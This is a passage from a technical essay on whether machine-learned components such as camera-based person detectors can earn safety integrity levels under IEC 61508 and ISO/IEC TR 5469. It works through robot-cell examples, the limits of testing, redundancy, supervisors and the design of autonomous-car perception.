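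Trying several models on the same test causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests ten candidates, all exactly at the SIL 2 limit, and keeps any that pass. If their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The final candidate therefore needs to be tested on fresh demands that were not used to choose it.

### The limits of testing

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot demonstrate the failure rates that life-critical systems need, because the tests would take too long. They also rejected the shortcut of writing several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments cannot confirm independence at such low rates.

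Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for T hours without failure will run for another t hours with probability T / (T + t). A year without failure therefore gives an even chance of another year without one, which is far short of one failure in 11,000 years. They found that adding good engineering practice and other evidence raised the level that developers could demonstrate, but not by enough for the most demanding requirements.

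Both papers concern software that people wrote, but their arguments apply at least as strongly to learned components. However, they do not rule out testing as evidence for functions that act on demand. If a staged entry takes five minutes, 299 entries take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250. Even the 29,956 for SIL 4 would take about 2,500 hours, which a determined company could manage. It would be harder to find tens of thousands of independent entries with a realistic range of people, clothing, postures and weather. Simulation can supply enough entries, but the developer then has to show that the simulated people are as difficult to detect as real ones.

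### Why benchmark accuracy is not a failure rate

Because staged demands are expensive, a developer may try to calculate the failure rate from a benchmark score. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1% of frames, and the robot stops if the detector finds someone in any of three consecutive frames. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing the person in all three frames would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which is better than SIL 4 requires.

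Now suppose that half of the missed frames show people the detector never recognises, perhaps because of their clothing. If everyone appears in the same number of frames, these people make up 0.5% of those who enter. The function then fails on at least 0.5% of demands, even though the detector's score per frame is unchanged. This failure rate is within the SIL 2 band and 5,000 times the rate calculated earlier.

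Published tracking results resemble the second case more than the first. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier study by Adelard, examines results from a set of pedestrian videos. The most accurate tracker in its comparison missed 24.4% of individual appearances and followed 21.9% of the pedestrians for less than a fifth of the time they were visible. If the misses were independent, a pedestrian visible in 20 frames would have about a one in 50 million chance of being followed for so little of that time. Newer trackers miss fewer people, but that doesn't make their remaining errors independent.

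Extra sensors raise the same issue. According to ONR's 2021 study, if five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, a majority vote finds 99.1%. This figure doesn't hold if the models behind the sensors share a gap in their training data. To support a claim of independence, Adelard would want evidence that identifies possible shared causes of failure and shows why they don't occur.

Common benchmark measures differ in how close they are to a probability of failure on demand.

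| Measure | What it counts | Difference from failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers among all images | If 1% of images contain a person, always answering "no" scores 99% |
| Precision | Correct detections among all detections | It concerns unnecessary stops, not missed people |
| Recall | Images of people in which the model finds them | One minus recall is a miss rate, but per image and not per entry |
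| Area under the ROC curve | How well the scores separate the two classes over all thresholds | The installed system uses only one threshold |
| Mostly lost | People followed for less than 20% of the time they are visible | It counts people, but the function may need more or less than 20% |

The most useful figure is the share of entries on which the whole function fails to stop the robot in time. For a function in frequent use, the developer has to multiply that share by the number of entries per hour. In a cell that people enter ten times an hour, the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows only one miss in a million entries. A SIL 1 function that is needed once a year can fail on up to one demand in ten.

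### Whether learned behaviour can have a SIL

Experts disagree about the remaining claim, which concerns systematic failures. Braband and Schäbe think a SIL can apply to an AI system. Hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box, so engineers can set the required level without knowing what is inside. To show that the AI achieves the level, they would count its errors as random dangerous failures and give them part of the permitted total. This departs from the usual treatment of software errors as systematic, and it requires the AI system to be statistically predictable.

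Their example is a component that labels objects "left" or "right" according to one measurement. The measurements for each kind of object follow a normal distribution, and the dangerous error is to label a left object "right". The algorithm's share of the SIL 1 limit is 0.05. Half of this allows for left objects that fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, and the other half allows for a bad estimate of the mean or standard deviation. A developer who knew both exactly would place the cut-off 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for left objects. A developer who has to estimate them from 100 examples uses pessimistic values for both, which moves the cut-off to about 2.56.

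The calculation works because the developer knows that the distributions are normal, so Braband and Schäbe call the example academic. Nobody knows the distribution of images of people in a robot cell. Braband and Schäbe leave a slightly harder case as a research challenge: sorting two-dimensional points into two classes when the model that generated them is unknown. They conclude that if nobody can produce a safety argument for that case under checkable assumptions, at least some kinds of AI algorithm are unsuitable for safety functions.

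Others would rely on statistical evidence without modelling the data. ONR's 2021 study suggests Conservative Bayesian Inference, which combines test results with prior confidence from the way the system was developed. The developer doesn't need a full distribution of possible failure rates. A partial statement is enough, such as 80% confidence that the camera misses fewer than 0.1% of people. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits the statement. For a SIL 2 claim, this puts the 80% at a miss rate of 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%. After n failure-free demands, the confidence in SIL 2 is

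0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This confidence reaches 95% after 173 demands, or after 326 if it starts at 50%. The 326 is higher than the earlier 299 because the 95% means something different here. It is the degree of belief that this particular camera meets the limit, whereas the earlier test only ensured that a camera at the limit would rarely pass.

The method reduces the number of tests needed only if someone can justify the initial 80%. According to the study, there is little theory connecting development techniques with the reliability they produce, even for conventional software. For a network trained on a new collection of images, 80% would be largely a guess.

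On a stricter view, no number of tests can establish systematic capability, because IEC 61508 bases that rating on how the makers developed the element. Adelard comes close to this view. The 2026 study accepts that treating a model's errors as random is practical, because nobody can list the inputs that cause them. But it warns that a model's behaviour can change abruptly between two test cases, so passing both doesn't guarantee that it would pass a case between them. It concludes that AI components cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications.

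Treating learned errors as random has a further weakness, because the usual calculation for redundancy does not apply to them. Engineers install two channels to protect against random failures because two relays rarely fail at the same moment. If each channel fails independently on 5% of demands, both fail on 0.25%. But two copies of the same model that receive the same image make the same mistake, so the second copy does not reduce the failure rate.

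The strict view is right about what the standard requires, but how much weight it deserves in practice depends on the integrity level. The standard relies on development techniques largely because nobody can measure very low software failure rates. For a function that acts on demand at SIL 1, and perhaps at SIL 2, a developer can measure the rate. At those levels, a well-designed test is arguably better evidence than a record of good practice whose effect nobody has quantified. The developer would still need conventional evidence for the surrounding software and a disciplined process for the data. At SIL 3 and above, the test's assumptions are so hard to satisfy that a good result should not persuade an assessor on its own.

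### A model that outputs a SIL

Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) tried to derive a level from the properties of the algorithm. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* describes a program that converts a developer's self-assessment into an achievable SIL. The team includes engineers from Pepperl+Fuchs and the certification company TÜV Nord.

The developer scores 44 requirements, most of them from 0 (not met) to 1 (fully met). Like the IET's questions, they cover the type of algorithm, explanation, fault diagnosis and robustness. They also cover hazard analysis, coding standards, access to the system and the number of redundant channels.

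Experts first wrote four ideal profiles, for SIL 1, SIL 2, SIL 3 and "not suitable". The SIL 3 profile has full scores for the general requirements and 0 for deep learning. A small neural network, which the team calls a Self-Enforcing Network, then compares the developer's scores with each profile. It calculates a weight for each requirement:

weight = 0.1 × profile value × importance

The importance is 1 for explainability and for characteristics of the whole system, and 0.5 for general requirements. If a is the developer's score, the match with a profile is the sum over all requirements of

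(weight × a) / (1 + |weight × a|)

For a requirement with a profile value of 1, a full score adds 0.091 to the match if the importance is 1 and 0.048 if it is 0.5. The program also calculates the distance between the developer's scores and each profile. If the best match and the shortest distance indicate different profiles, the result is inconclusive. The team tried four examples.

| Example | Best match | Shortest distance |
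|---|---|---|
| Simple deterministic network with explanations | SIL 2 | SIL 2 |
| Deep learning without explanations | Not suitable | Not suitable |
| Deep learning with partial explanations | Not suitable | SIL 1 |
| Rule-based algorithm | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |

To validate the program, Klüver and colleagues re-entered the four expert profiles and checked that it recognised them. All four distances were necessarily zero, because the inputs were identical to the stored profiles. The check confirms that the program reproduces the experts' opinions, but it doesn't test whether components that resemble the SIL 2 profile fail on fewer than 1% of demands. The team used no failure data.

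The first example reaches SIL 2 despite scoring 0 for hazard and risk analysis, because high scores elsewhere compensate. Without that analysis, nobody knows which failures are dangerous or which level the function needs. The result also depends partly on a level someone has already assigned, because one input is the machine's performance level, a rating on a scale parallel to the SIL.

Klüver and colleagues acknowledge that the choice and scoring of the requirements may be subjective, and they recommend involving more experts. The program could still be useful as a checklist, since it shows the shortfall from SIL 3 on each requirement. They plan a version that starts with the required SIL and checks whether a component meets it, which is closer to how assessors work.

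In 2023, Diemert and colleagues proposed combining the SIL that a function needs with the complexity of the AI's inputs and outputs to determine the level of rigour that developers should apply. This seems more realistic than predicting what a component can achieve, although someone still has to show that the added rigour reduces failures.

### The nuclear regulator's studies

The studies for ONR classify the AI's role instead of its algorithm. The 2021 study combines the importance of the safety function with the AI's autonomy to give an "assurance challenge level" from 1 to 4, where 4 is the hardest to assure. It presents the levels as illustrative.

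| Safety criticality | Gives advice | Acts under supervision | Acts alone for part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 4 |

For example, an alarm that warns operators of possible faults in a reactor core is level 3, and a fully autonomous protection system is level 4. A linear model and a large network in the same role get the same level, so the scheme helps a regulator decide where to begin but not which model to accept. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) keeps autonomy and the consequences of failure as headings for modelling risk, and adds one for other risk factors.

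ONR's rules for computer-based safety systems require a two-part justification that resembles the two claims behind a SIL. The first part is "production excellence", which means showing that the developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning. The second consists of independent checks that the finished system is fit for its purpose. Adelard finds both parts difficult for AI. Good practice is still changing, and following it may not prevent errors in the trained model. The independent team often has to treat the model as a black box and can do little more than test it.

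ONR has nevertheless become more open to AI. In May, ONR (2026) reported that a trial project with industry, known as a regulatory sandbox, had shown that companies could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses under the existing rules. ONR's project report, *Regulatory sandboxing*, is not a formal regulatory position. ONR's optimism is compatible with Adelard's doubts about reliability because nuclear site operators must justify the risk of the whole system. An unreliable component may be acceptable if other equipment contains its failures, or if it removes more risk than it adds.

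### Gates and trade-offs

A safety function must meet its failure limit and have the necessary systematic capability, and exceeding one requirement does not make up for missing the other. The IET's four questions are less clear-cut, but a favourable answer can compensate for an unfavourable one only if both affect the same quantity or provide evidence for the same claim.

The clearest trade-off is between the model's error rate and failure identification. If a model makes 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per hour and its monitor has 99% diagnostic coverage, 10⁻⁶ errors per hour go undetected. A model with 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per hour and 90% coverage gives the same result. An engineer can choose between the two designs because both are measured in undetected dangerous errors per hour, provided that each coverage figure is realistic and the machine can reach a safe state in time.

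Explanation and resilience testing can partly replace each other because both help find conditions where the model fails. If nobody can explain the camera's output, the developer can test it with more kinds of clothing, lighting and posture, but testers may not think of the condition that matters. Even a good explanation of why the camera misses people in dust masks does not reduce the number it misses.

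Some answers limit or rule out a claim, however good the other answers are. If the model keeps learning in service, the failure count never applies to the version in use, even if the model gives good explanations or responds robustly to fog. A model with no limit on its running time is unacceptable where stopping is dangerous. The developer cannot include a foreseeable condition in the claim if there are no test results for that condition.

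It is better for an assessor to ask which claim each unfavourable answer weakens, and whether anything else supports that claim, than to give each answer a level and accept the lowest. The stricter method would prevent high scores elsewhere from hiding a missing hazard analysis, but it would also penalise an unexplained model even if a simple fixed limit blocked all its dangerous outputs. For the robot cell, the lack of an explanation might be tolerable at SIL 2 if the tests are broad enough. Missing 5% of people when the lens is dirty would not be tolerable while the operating conditions still include dusty winters and nothing stops the robot when the lens needs cleaning.

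## A worked screening, and what to do when an answer is no

This section applies the whole screening to the robot cell, using invented details. An industrial robot stacks crates behind a fence with a locked gate. Operators should shut the robot down before they unlock the gate, but about once every two years someone goes in while it is running. The safety function has to stop the robot before that person can reach it, and the risk assessment requires SIL 2. Because such entries happen less than once a year, SIL 2 allows the function to fail on at most 1% of demands. A switch on the gate would detect most entries, but not someone who climbs the fence or is still inside when a colleague closes the gate.

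*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, deals with a similar cell. It uses an assumed maximum walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If detection takes 0.2 seconds and braking takes 0.5 seconds, a person covers 1.12 metres before the robot stops. The sensor therefore has to detect people at least that far outside the robot's reach, plus an allowance for outstretched arms.

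### Four candidates

No standard assigns the levels in this table. They are judgements, and each assumes that the rest of the safety chain is good enough.

| Candidate | Appropriate type? | Explainable? | Failure identification? | Resilience? | Likely class | Highest arguable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree on distance readings | Yes, though learning is hardly necessary | Yes, in full | Yes before use; sensor checks in service | Yes, if the sensors leave no gaps | I | SIL 2 |
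| Convolutional network on camera images | Yes, if the function must recognise people | Partly | Partly, with a separate monitor | Only with a check for a dirty lens | II | SIL 1 |
| Large pretrained vision-language model | No | No | Barely | Unknown | III | None |
| Controller that keeps learning in service | No | Only until it changes | Only until it changes | Only until it changes | III | None |

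The **decision tree** takes readings from eight distance sensors and has about a dozen branches, so an engineer can read all of it. Suppose she finds that no branch uses the two sensors nearest the floor, because everyone in the training data walked upright. The tree would miss someone who crawls under a conveyor to free a jammed crate. She can add a rule for those sensors and recheck the whole tree in an afternoon.

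By then the tree is practically ordinary code. An engineer could have written "stop if any reading is shorter than in the empty cell" without any training data. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, groups decision trees with hand-written rules. The evidence for SIL 2 would be the review of every branch, a drawing showing that no one can slip between the sensors, and a set of staged entries into the cell.

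The sensors may then limit the safety integrity level. Sick, a German sensor manufacturer, sells a safety camera that measures depth by timing reflected light. According to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* (2026), it is certified to performance level c, which corresponds roughly to SIL 1. A decision tree that relied on that camera alone could not support SIL 2, no matter how readable the tree was.

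A convolutional network is worth considering if the robot should stop for people but not for other moving objects. In Kurzidem and colleagues' cell, for example, the robot arm should keep working when automated vehicles pass. The developer would need explanations tested on planted faults, a measured detection rate for the monitor, and a miss rate for each operating condition.

The network from the earlier sections missed 5% of people when the lens was dirty, and 1.15% overall in a dusty winter. If a sharpness check stopped the robot whenever the lens was dirty, the remaining misses would total 0.15% of all entries (0.07% from clear images and 0.08% from images with glare), well below the SIL 2 limit.

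The claim also needs systematic capability, which is the harder part. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, works through a comparable case, a warehouse vehicle with cameras and a neural network that estimates the distance to everything in view. Ordinary software uses these estimates to trigger a protective stop. ISO and IEC put the network in class II because they consider that methods exist for every property it needs. But they work out only part of the analysis for one property and give no SIL. Until TS 22440 provides agreed requirements, an assessor has little to check a SIL 2 claim against, so SIL 1 seems the highest level a developer could argue for.

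Kurzidem and colleagues think it is impossible to set definite requirements for the model's performance at the outset. They propose repeating a cycle of data collection, training, evaluation and mitigation until there is enough evidence. This is a realistic way to develop the network, though only fresh tests of the final version count towards the SIL claim.

The **vision-language model** takes an image and a written question, such as "Is anyone in the cell?" Its training images probably cover more clothing and postures than the developer could photograph, so it might do well in staged entries. But the developer doesn't know what those images were, so can't tell which conditions are missing. Text on a poster or a jacket might influence the answer. Speed is also a problem, because if an answer takes 1.5 seconds, a person walks 2.4 metres before the robot begins to brake.

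A developer could freeze a copy of the model, use the same question every time and limit the answer to yes or no. That would make failure counts meaningful, but it wouldn't provide a way to show systematic capability. For now the model is more useful in development. For example, it could find unusual photographs for the network's test set, and people could check its choices.

The **learning controller** adjusts the robot's movements by trial and error and keeps doing so in the plant, so no test result applies to the version in use. In two years it would run for about 17,500 hours with just one unexpected entry. The developer should freeze it and start the screening again. If the frozen controller is a small network with few inputs, it may belong in class II.

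### Giving the stop to a laser scanner

The developer can keep the camera network and use a conventional laser scanner for the SIL 2 stop. The scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits and stops the robot if anything is inside a stored boundary, called the protective field, so it does not have to recognise people.

The network monitors the area outside the fence. When someone walks towards the gate, it signals the robot's ordinary controller to slow the robot and finish the current movement. The robot is then usually standing still before anyone enters, so there is no movement left for the safety stop to halt. Under TR 5469, the network is at usage level C because it is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly.

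Slowing a robot early doesn't always require learning. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the scanner itself adjusts the speed. Between the protective field, at distance d₀, and a wider warning field, at distance d₁, the robot's share of its normal speed is

s(d) = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

where d is the distance to the nearest person. With boundaries at 1 and 3 metres, someone 2 metres away halves the speed. A network is only worth adding if it reacts earlier than the scanner or ignores things that the scanner would slow down for.

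To keep the network at level C, the developer has to show that it can't interfere with the stop:

- The scanner's stop signal reaches the motors without passing through the computer that runs the network.
- The network can lower the robot's speed but can't raise it above the normal limit, and the protective field is large enough for that limit. A network that always reports "nobody there" then leaves the scanner's protection intact.
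- The network can't change the protective field. Some scanners use a smaller field when the robot moves slowly. A safety-rated speed monitor then has to select the field, because the network's signal doesn't prove that the robot has slowed down.
- A crash or overload of the network can't delay the safety controller. Separate hardware is the simplest way to ensure this.

A good test is to repeat the staged entries with the network's output forced to its worst values, then with it disconnected, and then with the connection flooded with data.

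Changes to the scanner's settings need the same care. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones*, cameras track where people stand over time, and software uses the records to propose new protective fields. The tracking isn't involved in stopping the robot, but if it misses a place where people often stand, the proposed field may be wrong. This use seems closer to level B, where AI helps develop the safety function, so an engineer should check each proposal against the required stopping distance.

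### How the network can raise the demand rate

Even with perfect separation, the network can change how often the robot has to make a safety stop. TR 5469's example of level C is a change in the demand rate. Suppose the scanner's safety function fails on 0.5% of demands, and the network brings the robot to rest before 90% of entries.

| Situation | Entries a year without a shutdown | Entries with the robot still moving | Entries in which the stop fails |
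|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 0.5 | 0.5 | One in 400 years |
| Network, same habits | 0.5 | 0.05 | One in 4,000 years |
| Network, changed habits | 50 | 5 | One in 40 years |

In the last row, operators have noticed that the robot always seems to stop for them, and they no longer shut it down first. The network works as well as before, but the stop now fails ten times as often as it would without a network. With five demands a year, the function is also no longer in the low-demand category, so the developer would have to show fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour instead of a 1% failure probability.

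False alarms can have a similar effect if people go in to find out why the robot keeps slowing down. The second row may also be optimistic, since heavy dust could affect the camera and the scanner at once.

The developer should therefore calculate the required SIL as if the network did not exist. If the calculation included the tenfold improvement in the second row, the network would be part of the risk reduction and would no longer be in level C. The plant should also record every entry without a shutdown and compare the number with the risk assessment, because otherwise nobody would notice a rise until the stop failed.

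### Supervisors

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes three other arrangements, which developers can use separately or together. One is a supervisor, a conventional function that keeps a learned component's outputs within safe limits. It suits a network that has to control the robot's speed directly.

Suppose the robot moves towards a person at speed v, reacts after 0.2 seconds and then slows by 4 metres per second every second. The person may be walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The distance they need between them is

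1.6 × (0.2 + v/4) + 0.2v + v²/8

The first term is the distance the person walks, and the other two are the distances the robot covers while reacting and braking. The three add up to about 2 metres at 2 metres per second, and about 1.05 metres at 1 metre per second. If the scanner measures 1.5 metres, the supervisor allows at most 1.5 metres per second, whatever speed the network requests.

The supervisor protects the person even if nobody can explain the network or detect its errors, but it needs a limit that engineers can calculate and a measurement they can trust. TR 5469 warns that limits can also be too tight. If they are, the robot always moves at the limit and the network adds nothing. Limiting only the output is usually unsuitable for machines that respond slowly, because the machine may enter a dangerous state before a correction takes effect. One remedy is to calculate the states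 from which a conventional controller can still keep the machine safe, and to hand control to that controller before the machine leaves them.

More detailed calculations let people and robots work closer together. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate every position the person and the robot could reach. These let a robot keep working when someone is about 20 centimetres away, whereas a typical light curtain stops it as soon as anyone crosses the boundary. However, the methods require continuous measurements of the person's position. If a learned camera system supplies them, the network is again part of the safety function, and its errors can defeat the supervisor.

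### Switching to a simpler controller

In the second arrangement, the learned component controls the machine until a monitor detects a problem, and then a conventional back-up takes over. The back-up can simply cut the power, or it can be a less efficient controller, such as one that moves the robot slowly along a fixed path to a parking position.

Switching to a back-up restricts the learned component less than a supervisor does, but it depends on failure identification. If the monitor doesn't detect that the network has missed a person, the back-up never starts. So if the answer to the IET's question about failure identification is no, switching can't be the main protection.

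The monitor, the switch and the back-up are all part of the safety function and must meet its required safety integrity level. Developers can easily neglect the back-up because it rarely runs. If someone installs a conveyor across a fixed back-up path that was safe when the plant opened, nobody may notice the problem until the robot has to use that path.

### Redundant models and common causes

The third arrangement uses several models, preferably different ones. In the robot cell, the robot could stop if either of two models detected a person. Suppose each model misses one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

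Now suppose that 10% of each model's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a posture that neither was trained on. If p is each model's miss rate and β is the shared fraction, the pair's miss rate is

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. Adding the second model therefore cuts the chance of a miss by a factor of about ten, instead of the thousand it would if the models' misses were independent. Shared misses account for more than 99% of the remaining probability.

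Improving the models separately may not help much. Each model misses ten people in 10,000 entries, and one of those misses is shared. If further training removes eight of the nine unshared misses, each model misses two people instead of ten, but the pair still misses one in 10,000. Developers gain more by looking for what causes the shared misses.

For hardware, engineers usually estimate the shared fraction from a checklist of design features, such as separate cables and different manufacturers. It is unclear how to score two trained models this way. TR 5469 suggests that developers use simulation to show that there are no common-cause failures, but a simulation can only reveal the causes that someone included in it. Measuring the joint failures directly takes a lot of testing, because a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 needs as many failure-free entries as a claim of SIL 4.

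Two devices that work on different principles are easier to defend than two networks. A laser scanner and a camera share few design faults, and engineers can list what might still affect both, such as dust, a power cut or a large crate blocking the view. They can then address each one, for example by stopping the robot if either device is dirty.

### Systems in use and in development

Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* is a prototype that combines learned and conventional detection. An AI camera system lets a robot arm run at full speed when people are far away, slows it when someone is in a middle zone, and stops it when someone is in the inner zone. The prototype also uses conventional motion detection to help detect people who are partly hidden or wear unusual clothing. The institute claims no SIL or performance level for either part and regards the safety of AI components as an open issue.

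The robot is meant to continue at full speed when an automated vehicle passes. Motion detection can't tell a vehicle from a person, so something has to override it for vehicles. If the network did this and mistook a person for a vehicle, it would cancel the conventional protection.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a factory trial without this division of roles. A neural network estimates how much of an inner and an outer zone around a workstation is occupied. The robot stops if the figure for the inner zone exceeds 0.1%, and slows to 70% of its normal speed if only the outer zone exceeds that threshold. The developers call the monitor a research prototype and do not claim certification.

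Some manufacturers do claim safety integrity levels for products that use AI. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces SIL 1 certification for NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people and stop machines. The company also sells a cheaper sensor, NeuraSmart, to complement other protection, and gives no SIL for it. The announcement doesn't name the certifying body or the operating conditions, so it is hard to judge what the certificate covers.

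For the conventional part, Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* describes an ultrasonic sensor with a SIL 2 rating and fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That bound is 15% of the SIL 2 limit, which leaves 85% for the controller and the brake. Sonair claims that no combination of cameras and AI currently offers a certified backstop like this. Invanta would presumably disagree, though the level it claims is one lower. A builder who used the ultrasonic sensor to trigger the stop and a camera network for early slowing would have the design recommended here, with SIL 2 for the sensor and no SIL for the camera network.

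### When only a learned component can perceive the hazard

Critics of this approach object that it works only where a simple device can detect the danger. A laser scanner can detect something in a robot cell, but it can't detect that a traffic light is red or that a child is about to run into the road. TR 5469 seems to accept this for cars. In one of its examples, a protection layer separate from the route-planning layer can brake the vehicle, but the camera network is still at level A1, inside the safety function.

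The objection is weaker in factories. The network in PROTECT mainly distinguishes people from vehicles, so that the robot can keep working near a vehicle. A scanner that stopped the robot for both would protect people at least as well. Machine learning makes production more efficient here, which is a legitimate aim, but it isn't needed to detect the hazard.

Part of the road problem can be simplified in the same way. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect a large obstacle without identifying it, and a conventional function can then brake. This becomes less useful at higher speeds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that reacts in half a second and then slows by 6 metres per second every second needs 90 metres to stop. At that distance a simple sensor may not distinguish a tyre from a plastic bag, and braking hard for a bag on a motorway is dangerous too.

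The National Academies committee accepts that learned perception will never be perfect and says designers have to allow for this. If the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down as it approaches, because the camera may recognise the object at closer range. At 20 metres per second the same car needs only 43 metres to stop, so it has more time to identify the object. Slowing down helps when the network is uncertain, but not when it is wrong with high confidence.

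Developers can also restrict where and when the car drives itself, for example to motorways in daylight and good weather. The committee warns that a system that detects those conditions may itself use learned components and make mistakes. Conventional methods can easily check the car's position and the time of day, but detecting fog with them is harder.

These measures reduce the share of the risk that depends on the network but will not eliminate it. The critics are right that no conventional guard exists for the remaining risk, but that doesn't make the network more reliable. The developer can claim only the level that the evidence for the network supports. If the risk assessment requires a higher level, the car should drive more slowly, operate in fewer conditions or leave the task to a human driver.
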